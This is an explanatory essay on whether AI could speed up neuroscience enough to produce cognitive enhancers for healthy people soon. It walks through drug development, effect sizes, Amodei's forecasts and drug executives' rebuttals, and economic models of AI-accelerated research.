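# Will AI Speed Up Neuroscience Enough to Produce Cognitive Enhancers Soon?

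## What a cognitive enhancer is and how a drug is made

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or other intervention that improves attention, memory, reasoning or similar abilities in healthy people. Caffeine is the most familiar example, and some students and professionals also take prescription stimulants hoping to work better. Some AI developers predict that AI will soon fit decades of progress in biology and neuroscience into a few years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, extended that forecast to improving the minds of healthy people in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). If AI becomes as capable as these developers expect, how soon could a healthy adult take something that makes them think markedly better?

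### Cure, restoration and enhancement

The encyclopedia entry *Neuroenhancement* (Erler and Forlini, 2020) classifies definitions of enhancement by the method used and by the condition of the person using it. Definitions that are broad about method include schooling, memory training, exercise and coffee, while narrow ones include only biomedical means such as drugs and electrical brain stimulation. Definitions that are narrow about the person count only improvements in healthy people, while broad ones also count a drug that helps a dementia patient remember. The question about AI concerns healthy people and mostly biomedical methods, since the forecasters have a new drug or device in mind.

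The line between healthy and ill is not always clear. Mild forgetfulness at seventy, for example, may or may not be a disorder. Erler and Forlini leave that problem aside. Even so, the three projects that often share one name are different enough that progress in one may do little for the others.

Curing a brain disease means stopping the process that damages the brain. In Alzheimer's disease, two proteins, amyloid beta and tau, build up into toxic clumps, and neurons die. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026), the newest drugs clear amyloid very effectively but slow the disease only modestly, and no drug reverses the memory loss. Even a drug that halted the disease completely at its first sign would only preserve the mental abilities the patient already had.

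Restoring a lost function means working around the damage without repairing it. Researchers at Stanford are developing an artificial retina for people whose light-detecting cells no longer work. A camera supplies the images, and electrodes in the eye reproduce the signals that a working retina would send to the brain. Ordinary sight gives the engineers a known standard to aim for.

Researchers trying to raise healthy performance have no such standard, because there is no clump of protein to clear and no normal signal to copy. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes computer-assisted memory and cognition as possible in theory, but scientists understand the circuits of only a few brain areas, and they do not fully know even the inputs for learning and memory.

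In the early 2010s, researchers interviewed for Scientific American's *Turbocharging the Brain* disagreed about whether a good dementia drug would also sharpen a healthy mind. Some who had worked on memory drugs thought it unlikely, because they believed the chemistry of memory keeps itself in balance and resists change unless disease has upset it. Work on mice points the other way. By then, laboratories had more than 30 types of gene-altered mice that learned and remembered better than the average mouse, so the normal balance is not the best possible one, at least for mice on memory tests. But most of the roughly 200 mutations researchers had tried made the animals worse, which suggests that improvements exist but are hard to find.

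Treating impaired people and enhancing healthy ones also differ in risk. Tim Tully, who had spent years developing memory drugs, told Scientific American that such drugs might help people with a debilitating impairment but were "probably going to be too dangerous for anyone else". Someone who is losing their memory has reason to accept side effects that a healthy person would refuse. The neurologist Anjan Chatterjee agreed in an interview with Psychiatric Times that risks can be a greater concern for healthy people, but said they might not mind if they expect a large enough benefit.

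The three best-known stimulants do not fit neatly into these categories, and none has the official purpose of making a rested, healthy person think better. Caffeine tablets need no prescription in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines there, defines a stimulant in its *OTC Monograph M011* (2022) as a drug that "helps restore mental alertness or wakefulness during fatigue or drowsiness", which means it brings a tired person back to normal. Modafinil keeps people awake, and its label, Teva's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, covers adults with excessive sleepiness from narcolepsy, sleep apnea or shift work disorder. Methylphenidate, better known as Ritalin, dates from the 1950s, and doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

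Healthy people take the two prescription drugs anyway. This is off-label use, the use of an approved drug for a purpose or group that its approval does not cover. American doctors may prescribe drugs off-label, but manufacturers may not advertise them for off-label uses. Cephalon, then the maker of modafinil, paid the federal government and two states nearly $444 million for promoting modafinil and two other drugs for unapproved uses.

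This history matters for timing because a future enhancer could arrive the same way. A company would develop a drug for a disorder and get it approved for that use, and healthy people would then start taking it. Modafinil was first sold for narcolepsy, and Cephalon later got permission to sell it to shift workers, a much larger group.

### From target to approved drug

A company that aimed openly at healthy customers would face the same tests as any other drug maker. American rules count as a drug any product whose purpose is to affect a function of the body, according to Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials*, so a pill to improve memory is a drug even if its buyers have no disease. (There are looser routes. Some companies have tried to sell failed medicines as dietary supplements or "medical foods".)

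Making a drug begins with choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity the drug will change. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (Vost, Ziv and Deane, 2025) describes how researchers look for genetic or biochemical evidence that ties a molecule to a disease, then check that altering it has the effect they want. If they choose the wrong target, a compound can bind to it perfectly and still not help the patient. For an enhancer, the evidence would have to tie a molecule to better-than-normal memory or attention, which researchers study less often than illness.

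Chemists next search for a compound that acts on the target. They screen large collections of compounds, in the laboratory or on a computer, for "hits" that bind to it. They then improve the hits in repeated rounds of designing, making, testing and analysing. A usable drug has to bind strongly to its target and to little else, dissolve, survive the stomach and leave the body at a reasonable rate. A brain drug must also cross the blood–brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain.

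Much current AI work is on this step. Vost and colleagues compare the older approach to cutting a new key by studying other keys to the same lock, and the newer one to working from a blueprint of the lock. Generative models use the target's three-dimensional structure to propose molecules that fit it. A good fit raises the odds of a useful drug, but it can't make up for a badly chosen target.

Before people take the compound, researchers have to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The FDA's *Step 2* calls for detailed information on doses and toxicity at this stage, most of which has traditionally come from animals. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) changed its regulations to make clear that human cells, organs-on-chips (small devices that hold living human tissue) and computer models can supply safety evidence where appropriate, but it did not change the standard of evidence. All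 the work up to this point, from choosing the target to the last safety test, is called preclinical work.

Animfal tests also give the first hint of whether an enhancer works, but a researcher who runs only simple tests may wrongly report a success. The neurobiologist Alcino Silva described to Scientific American a strain of mouse that learned simple things faster than normal mice but could not complete an elaborate puzzle.

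Then come the trials in people, which the American regulations, in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, divide into three phases:

- Phase 1 asks how much of the drug a person can tolerate and what it does in the body. Some 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, take rising doses under close watch.
- Phase 2 asks whether the drug seems to work. Up to several hundred people with the condition take part, normally with a comparison group, and researchers record the common short-term side effects.
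- Phase 3 asks whether it really works, and for whom the benefits outweigh the risks. Several hundred to several thousand people take part, enough to reveal side effects that smaller trials would miss.

The words "seems" and "really" come from the University of North Carolina (UNC) summary of these questions for researchers, and they capture the difference well. Enhancers have a small advantage in phase 1 because the healthy volunteers are the kind of people who would later use the drug. A developer could therefore test their memory and reasoning from the start, whereas healthy volunteers can show little about the benefit of a dementia drug.

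For decades the FDA generally wanted two large trials with positive results, the second to confirm that the first was not a fluke. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial would become the default, according to the Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals, Aiming to Speed Access* (2026). BioPharma Dive noted that the agency may still ask for two in some cases. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's former drug director, expected the change to matter mainly for drugs against common diseases, because many drugs for cancer and rare diseases already won approval on a single trial. An enhancer for the general public would be more like a drug for a common disease than one for cancer or a rare disease.

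After the trials, the company submits all its data, from animal studies to phase 3 results, and reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective "for its intended use in the population studied" (FDA, *Step 4*). The company must also report on the drug's potential for abuse, which is a real concern with stimulants. Both the intended use and the population make approval harder for an enhancer. The developer has to name a use more specific than "thinking better" and show a benefit large enough to justify the risks to healthy people. Chatterjee suggested that the approval process itself might need to change.

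These steps are done in order because each supplies something the next one needs. Researchers set the first human doses from the preclinical results, design phase 2 with what phase 1 taught them about dose and side effects, and use the phase 2 results to decide whether a large trial is worth running. The order also protects people by limiting how many take the drug while little is known about it. American regulations do allow phases to overlap, and a company willing to risk the money can prepare a later trial before the earlier one ends. But the FDA's *Step 3* states that preclinical research cannot substitute for studies of what a drug does in the human body.

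### How researchers measure an improvement

"Markedly better" should be defined with a number. Researchers usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread.

On IQ tests, for example, the average is set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If the placebo group averages 100 and the drug group averages 103, then d = 3/15 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 in 100 people on the drug would score above the placebo average, compared with 50 in 100 people on the placebo. An effect of d = 1 would be 15 points, and about 84 in 100 people on the drug would score above the placebo average.

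The conversion to IQ points only illustrates the size of an effect. A drug with d = 0.2 on a test of sustained attention improves the average score on that test by 0.2 standard deviations, which would equal 3 points on an IQ scale. This doesn't mean the drug raised anyone's IQ by 3 points.

Effect size also determines how large a trial must be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need close to 400 people in each group. For d = 1, they need fewer than 20. A small trial would therefore be enough to show the benefit of a very powerful enhancer, but finding rare harms would still require a large one.

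### Powerful AI and the AI transition

Amodei's forecast is about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and controlling laboratory equipment. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together. In October 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He expects the great advances in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

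AI that meets this definition would help with some steps of drug making far more than others. Millions of copies could read every paper on memory, propose targets and design molecules, but the drug would still have to be tested in people. Amodei allows for this in his definition, noting that the physical world's response time may limit the system's speed.

The AI transition is the period in which AI passes human ability in most work and people make the main decisions about how to control it. It has no agreed beginning or end. An enhancer would have to arrive before those decisions to help people make them, though a later one could still be worth having.

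### The evidence

No one has yet seen powerful AI develop a drug, so all the evidence is indirect. Forecasts from AI developers and drug makers show what well-informed people expect, but many of these people have a commercial interest in what they predict. We can use theory to work out which steps more intelligence would shorten, but only if our assumptions about how discoveries happen are right. Past drug development provides real durations and failure rates, but for drugs that were developed without powerful AI and meant to treat disease.

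Trials of AI-discovered drugs are the closest thing to a direct test, though the drugs now in late trials came from AI that is several years old, and their developers intended them for patients. Results from brain research show where AI already speeds up the science, but a better map of the brain is still a long way from a drug. Experiments with existing stimulants measure how much those drugs help healthy brains. They can't set an upper limit on what a drug with an undiscovered mechanism could do.

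## What AI developers have predicted, and what drug makers reply

Almost every public forecast about AI and medicine is about disease. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of the few to discuss making healthy minds work better, in a short passage of its neuroscience chapter.

### Amodei's forecast for the brain

Amodei worked in neuroscience before he went into AI, building probes to study small groups of neurons. He expects powerful AI to speed up brain research about tenfold, as he does for the rest of biology, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He names four routes:

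- **Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics.** Existing drugs already alter alertness, perception and mood by acting on the brain's chemical messengers, and Amodei thinks AI can help to invent many more. This is the route that leads to a pill.
- **Measuring and changing the activity of neurons.** In optogenetics, for example, researchers add a gene that makes neurons respond to light, and can then switch them on and off. Amodei also mentions "molecular ticker tapes", a proposed method for recording when large numbers of individual neurons fire.
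- **Computational neuroscience.** Ideas from AI may help to explain how brain circuits compute, and perhaps what goes wrong in psychosis or mood disorders. Researchers studying artificial networks have already described one mechanism that later turned up in the brains of mice. Experiments on artificial networks are also much easier, since nobody has to cut into an animal.
- **Behavioural interventions.** AI could improve on the methods of psychiatry and psychology and help patients to stick to them. Amodei also imagines an "AI coach" that studies how a person deals with others and helps them become more effective.

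The coach could reach healthy adults soonest, because it is ordinary software. But it might help them the way a good adviser does, without improving their own memory or reasoning, and it isn't what most people mean by a cognitive enhancer.

Amodei guesses that these routes together would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI, and so might do it in 5 to 10 years with AI. He names depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, but notes that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He is less sure about conditions in which parts of the brain may have developed differently from the start, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. Treating those might require returning an adult brain to an earlier, more changeable state. Healthy adults who wanted to learn faster would probably also be interested in a safe way to do that,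 though Amodei does not discuss this.

Amodei then considers people who are not ill, many of whom have trouble focusing, feel drowsy, get anxious or lose their temper easily. Caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin already help with alertness or focus, and he thinks many more such drugs probably remain undiscovered. He also suggests that targeted light or magnetic fields might work. He hopes everyone will be able to get their brain "to behave a bit better".

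His most ambitious prediction is that moments of creative inspiration, compassion or meditative peace could fill a larger part of people's everyday lives. He adds that it is "probably also possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board".

That is Amodei's entire specific forecast about general cognitive enhancement, and it is cautious. He calls the improvement possible but doesn't say how large it would be or which of the four routes would produce it. He is much bolder in his summary of the chapter, where he thinks AI-accelerated neuroscience is likely to "greatly expand" human cognitive and emotional abilities. A brain that behaves "a bit better" might mean an effect of d = 0.2, or about 3 IQ points, while a great expansion would presumably mean d = 1 or more.

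The 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical advances would arrive between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote. He thought one form of enhancement, mind uploading (copying a brain's workings into software), was almost certainly possible in principle but probably too hard to achieve in 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

### How the forecast lost its condition

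The forecast was still conditional at the start of 2026. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated his definition of powerful AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected such a system within a year or two. On that schedule, the 5 to 10 years would begin in 2027 or early 2028 and end between 2032 and 2038.

Amodei's predictions are also conditional in another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for only another year or two. He expected that "if my predictions about AI are correct", there would soon be many treatments that work very well from the start, and he asked regulators to prepare for them. The part of the essay on medicine mentions better mental health but not improving healthy minds.

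In an August 2026 post quoted by the newsletter Transformer, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people found it deceptive. He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises. He thought that actually curing cancer would work better than promising to.

He stood by the forecast, though. Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* quotes him as saying that month that AI could help cure most human diseases within 5 to 10 years. On 23 September, Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the same forecast alongside news that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. As these outlets reported it, the forecast no longer mentions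 powerful AI, and a reader would naturally count the years from 2026.

In a November 2026 video for Anthropic's roadshow, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. A roadshow is the presentation a company makes to investors before it first sells shares to the public. The passage quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) includes the condition "if we do this right", but does not make the date depend on powerful AI arriving first.

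EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the claims about each disease had also become simpler. In 2024 Amodei expected most cancer to disappear but thought some rare and difficult kinds might persist. He predicted prevention for Alzheimer's but warned that existing damage could be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease among the illnesses for which he expected better treatment. The phrase "relics of the past" covers all of these diseases, and it would be false if millions of people still had Alzheimer's in 2036 because the damage occurred before prevention was available.

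The roadshow forecast is closer to the 2024 forecast than it looks. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before November 2036. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the 2024 forecast would put the advances between the end of 2032 and the end of 2037, and most of that period falls before the roadshow deadline. Amodei may have been assuming that powerful AI would arrive early, but listeners can't judge that assumption if they aren't told about it. If powerful AI came only in 2035, the roadshow forecast would almost certainly fail, while the 2024 forecast could still come true.

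None of these later statements, as reported, includes a promise of benefits for healthy people, so Amodei's forecast for cognitive enhancement is still the one he made in 2024.

### What other developers expect

Demis Hassabis has made equally bold forecasts about disease. He heads Google DeepMind, founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs, and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade. According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, he also thinks AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that he hopes to produce dozens of drugs a year and to build a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts a treatment's effects before anyone tries it on a patient.

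Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been vaguer. Transformer reports that in September 2025 he wrote that AI could "maybe" figure out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power, if AI kept improving as OpenAI expected. He gave no date. TechSpot reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months and thought AI could eventually make death a choice.

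Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long worked at Google, puts enhancement at the centre of his forecast. In his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that this will multiply human intelligence many times over by 2045. He is describing a device rather than a drug, and the basic technology for it does not exist yet.

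| Speaker | When | Forecast | By what date | Covers healthy people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Brains connected to computers, with a vast gain in intelligence | 2030s for the connection, 2045 for the full gain | Yes |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Most mental illness cured; better cognition "probably" possible | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Yes |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | An end to disease | About a decade | No |
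| Altman | September 2025 | AI may work out how to cure cancer | None given | No |
| Amodei | August and September 2026 | AI could help cure most diseases | 5 to 10 years | No |
| Brockman | November 2026 | Significant progress in treating disease | 12 to 18 months | No |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Four major kinds of illness become "relics of the past" | Less than a decade | No |

Two of the seven forecasts cover healthy people. Both date from 2024, and only Amodei's includes drugs. Citing the AI industry's confidence about cures as evidence that enhancers are coming requires an inference that most of these speakers have not made.

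### What the drug makers reply

In early November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published the views of several pharmaceutical executives on these promises. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was the harshest, calling the promises "complete BS", according to Shrivastav. Leiden said that Vertex had let about 50 AI companies analyse a set of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a viable drug on its own.

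*龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, summarised two more replies from the same report. Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, said disease and biology are complicated and it may be a little early to say AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientist, did not believe AI would turn a 15-year process into a 5-year one.

In March, David Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, said AI was "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). On 11 November he replied directly to the roadshow video, writing that the outcome Amodei described would be amazing but is not likely (post reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). His reasons were that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and that randomised trials in people take longer than anything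 else in the process. He expected AI to bring steady, incremental progress.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, gave the most detailed reply. He told the *Financial Times* later that month that scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. According to Stenlund (2026), in *Novartis vd*, Narasimhan thinks this matters because people understand a much larger share of language and computer code, so AI models can learn and predict far more in those areas.

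Narasimhan also gave numbers for what Novartis hopes to gain from AI:

- In the early stage, before human trials, AI could take up to two years off work that normally lasts about four.
- Within a decade, the average time to develop a drug could fall from 12 years to 8.
- The share of drug candidates that succeed after entering human trials could rise from 8 percent to 12 percent.

These would be large gains by the industry's standards. Raising the success rate from 8 to 12 percent would cut the number of candidates a company needs in trials for each successful drug from 12 or 13 to about 8. The early stage would supply at most two of the four years saved, so Novartis must expect to save at least two later. Its executives seem to disagree on the details or to count the stages differently. According to Fortune, Fiona Marshall, who leads its biomedical research, thought AI could eventually save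 five years in discovery alone, which is longer than the whole early stage in Narasimhan's account. Both expect human trials to remain.

Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, describes a similar gradual change. Pfizer uses AI to draft documents and summarise thousands of safety reports, and it hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Boshoff as saying AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day".

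The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe pointed to a more basic problem, the terrible state of much of the data AI would need. Drug researchers have "piles and piles" of it, he wrote in a passage quoted by Transformer, but they don't know how to clean and categorise it, or even whether anyone can. Important details may be missing because nobody wrote them down at the time. More intelligence can't recover measurements that no one took, though it might help to sort old records.

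Fidji Simo, a cofounder of ChronicleBio, which collects biological data, considers the lack of suitable data a larger obstacle than regulation in many areas, Webull reports. She is hopeful about cancer because researchers have spent decades gathering patients' genetic, imaging and treatment records. Much of this data does not exist for complex chronic diseases.

Developers of a cognitive enhancer would have even less data to work with. Hospitals collect data on people who are ill, but nobody has a comparable archive of healthy adults who have taken many different compounds and completed the same tests of memory and reasoning, so developers would have to create most of it.

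### What the speakers know and what they stand to gain

Amodei probably knows more than any drug executive about how fast AI is improving, because he runs one of the companies improving it. He also has research experience in biology, which most AI executives lack. But he has not taken a drug through trials. In 2024 he wrote that he had not followed computational neuroscience closely in recent years, and he called his predictions guesses.

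Amodei has a larger stake in the outcome now than when he wrote the 2024 essay. The essay helped Anthropic by making its future product look immensely valuable, but Amodei stated many doubts in it. He also said at the time that he had talked little about AI's benefits partly because he risked sounding like a propagandist. The roadshow video was part of an effort to sell shares. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic has also been hiring biologists and buying biotech companies, so it now hopes to earn money from drugs as well as AI. The essay therefore deserves more weight than the video, even though the video is newer.

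Unlike the others, Hassabis has solved a real problem in biology, with AlphaFold. But predicting a protein's shape is still far from curing a disease. His own drug company, Isomorphic, raised $5 billion in November 2026 and had still not begun a human trial, according to the same summary. Altman linked a possible cancer cure to a huge amount of computing power, which his company needs investors to pay for.

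Drug makers know how often promising compounds fail because they have paid for the failures. They also gain when investors believe that trials, manufacturing and sales are the hard part, because established drug companies are good at those things. Their shareholders would be worse off if AI firms could design and test medicines without them.

Still, drug makers are investing in AI. Eli Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia announced in January that they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi each work with OpenAI or Anthropic. 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026), an article written by AI from third-party data, reports these deals. The companies' spending shows that they see some use in AI, and Ricks can consistently invest in it while doubting that it will end four major diseases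 in ten years.

Narasimhan is the most persuasive of the sceptics. As a director of Anthropic he has reason to want its forecasts believed, yet he contradicted its chief executive within two weeks of the roadshow video. As head of Novartis he has the opposite interest, so he wasn't speaking purely against his own advantage. His 5 percent should not count as a measurement, because nobody has a list of everything that happens in the body from which to calculate a share. Another critic, quoted by Marcus, put the available data at less than 1 percent of biology. The figures reflect a belief among experienced people that most of biology is still unknown.

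The cardiologist Eric Topol considers himself a Hassabis "superfan" and says he is very optimistic about AI's effect on health, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. He nevertheless called curing all these diseases within ten years impossible.

### Today's tools and future AI

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Leiden's experience at Vertex concerns what AI companies could do with a set of existing compounds. Amodei's forecast was about a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He had written two years earlier that he was "not talking about AI as merely a tool to analyze data". The failure of 50 firms to find a drug in Vertex's data is weak evidence about how a virtual biologist would perform.

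It isn't clear how bad the result was for the tools of the time, because the published accounts leave out when the 50 firms did the work and how well human chemists would have done with the same compounds. Most compounds in any company's collection never become drugs. The result is good evidence against firms that claimed their software could already do the job alone. Leiden used it that way, saying that in Vertex's experience such claims were not real.

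AI is also beginning to do some of the work beyond data analysis that Amodei had in mind. On 5 November 2026 Anthropic announced that researchers working with Claude had built a vault, a large hollow particle found in human cells, inside simpler cells and determined its structure. Claude helped search databases, design DNA and analyse microscope images, and it helped cut one purification step from about three days to 90 minutes, 金融界 reported. But scientists have studied vaults for about 40 years, and even with the new structure they have not established what vaults do. Even if AI speeds up each experiment, explaining the biology may still take a long time.

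Other objections apply to AI of any ability. If scientists have not measured how a disease develops in living people, even a more intelligent system has to wait for someone to measure it. Transformer disputes the reply that superintelligent AI would simulate whatever it could not observe. The article notes that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining, not from the laws of physics, and that no comparable collection exists for cancer. Amodei agrees that experiments take time and that data are often poor, but he thinks powerful AI would find better ways of getting data. The sceptics think the waiting would remain.

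Ricks's remark about human trials is also of this kind. The estimates of how long testing takes today are similar. Amodei puts the usual time in the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years, OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials, and *MIT Technology Review* gives 7 years. But Amodei expects drugs with large effects to get through much faster.

Even if testing still takes seven years, a new drug could arrive within a decade, contrary to what some critics suggest. A compound that entered trials by late 2029 could reach patients in 2036. But if that first compound failed in its last trial, there would be no time to learn from the failure and test another. By Novartis's figures, about 92 percent of candidates that enter human trials fail at some point. Testing many candidates at once would improve the odds, but only if they did not all depend on the same mistaken idea about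 the disease.

The sceptics' case is therefore strong against the roadshow forecast, which gives a date and predicts the end of whole classes of disease. It is weaker against Amodei's 2024 essay, because most of the executives described what AI does for their companies now, while his forecast depends on much more capable AI. Narasimhan's targets are probably the best guide to what a well-informed drug maker expects if AI keeps improving but does not transform the whole process. Under those targets, a drug project started today would still take around 8 to 12 years.

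None of the executives was asked about healthy people, and their objections do not all apply equally to enhancers. Eliminating cancer would take treatments for hundreds of different diseases, while one good drug would be enough for an enhancer to succeed. However, the executives' objection about missing knowledge applies more strongly to enhancers, because scientists know even less about how to improve a healthy memory than about why memory fails in disease.

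## The argument that biology could advance tenfold faster

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on a view of how discoveries happen. He defended that view at some length for biology in general, then extended it to neuroscience in a few sentences.

### The steps of the argument

Amodei's reasoning has five steps:

1. A small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. Most of them are tools or methods for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, gene editing and better microscopes. He guesses that biologists make about one a year, and that together these account for more than half of all progress.
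2. What limits the rate of these discoveries is the supply of talented, creative researchers.
3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can work on them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would add so much talent that such discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries, so the whole field would speed up about as much.

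Ten major discoveries a year would add up to 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, as many as human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years.

Amodei gives three reasons for the second step. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck in a long search. Scientists often could have made the discoveries years earlier. And many came from small projects that nobody thought promising at first, so a shortage of money can't have been the main obstacle.

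His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing method. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He thinks someone better at connecting what biologists already know may be able to make hundreds of discoveries.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

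Amodei does not think intelligence is always what a project lacks. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and he asks what would play the part of the planes if intelligence became plentiful. He lists five things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
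- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence would help them mainly by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even an enormously capable AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Human constraints.** Researchers may not break the law or harm people, and institutions and habits are slow to change. The rules for clinical trials belong here.
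- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, and every computation uses some minimum of energy.

He thinks the first three limits matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important once trials begin. He also expects every limit except the physical laws to loosen with time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help redesign the trial system. If he is right, intelligence will achieve least in the first years after powerful AI arrives, which matter most to anyone hoping for an early enhancer.

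### Why ten years and not one

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in 1. Although 1,000 years in 10 and 100 years in 1 are both hundredfold speed-ups, the second leaves less time for serial steps, which have to follow one another.

Suppose a discovery takes five experiments of six months each, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next. A thousand laboratories working on it together would still need two and a half years. If each laboratory worked on a different discovery, they would finish all thousand in the same time, but they would have finished none after one year. In ten years they could complete four rounds of discoveries, each building on the one before.

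Extra researchers therefore increase the number of discoveries much more easily than they shorten the wait for a particular one. The wait matters more to someone who wants a memory drug, and a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery would not necessarily bring that drug in a tenth of the time. Parallel work would still help, because developers could pursue fifty possible targets at once.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones built a mathematical model to answer Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence. The model treats research as a set of tasks, and AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

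Jones expresses the last of these through the kind of average he uses to combine the tasks. With an ordinary average, improving a single task can raise the result without limit. With a harmonic mean, the slow tasks limit the result. For example, a driver who covers half the distance at 30 kilometres per hour can't average more than 60 for the whole trip, however fast the car goes on the other half. An earlier study by Jones and a colleague estimated this effect in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. That study looked at how different people's contributions combine, so its results may apply less well to machines.

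With the harmonic mean, and with a third of research spending going to things other than labour, Jones gets these results:

| Change in AI | Speed of research compared with now |
|---|---|
| Infinitely good at half of the tasks that machines and materials now do | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely good at all of those tasks | 2.25 times |
| Also takes over 25 percent of human research tasks, and is infinitely good at everything it does | 4 times |
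| Also takes over 90 percent of human research tasks, and is infinitely good at everything it does | 225 times |

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks people do now to produce a tenfold speed-up, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80 percent, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines. So the model does not rule out Amodei's tenfold estimate. In it, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how intelligent it is, and powerful AI as Amodei defines it could do a very wide range.

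Jones nevertheless expects progress to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, very intelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work, the gain may be modest. Amodei sees AlphaFold as a proof of principle for what AI can do in biology, while Jones sees it as a radical improvement in one part of drug design that did little to speed up the rest.

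Even Jones's figures may be too high for work that involves a lot of waiting. In his model, a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on the remaining tasks. This works when the laboratory needs more technicians or mice, but money can't make a mouse age faster. If 30 percent of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, the project can go at most 3.3 times as fast.

### Forethought's argument from research effort

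*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar forecast by a different method. It adds up all the thinking that people and AI put into research and considers how fast the total could grow. It says little about particular discoveries.

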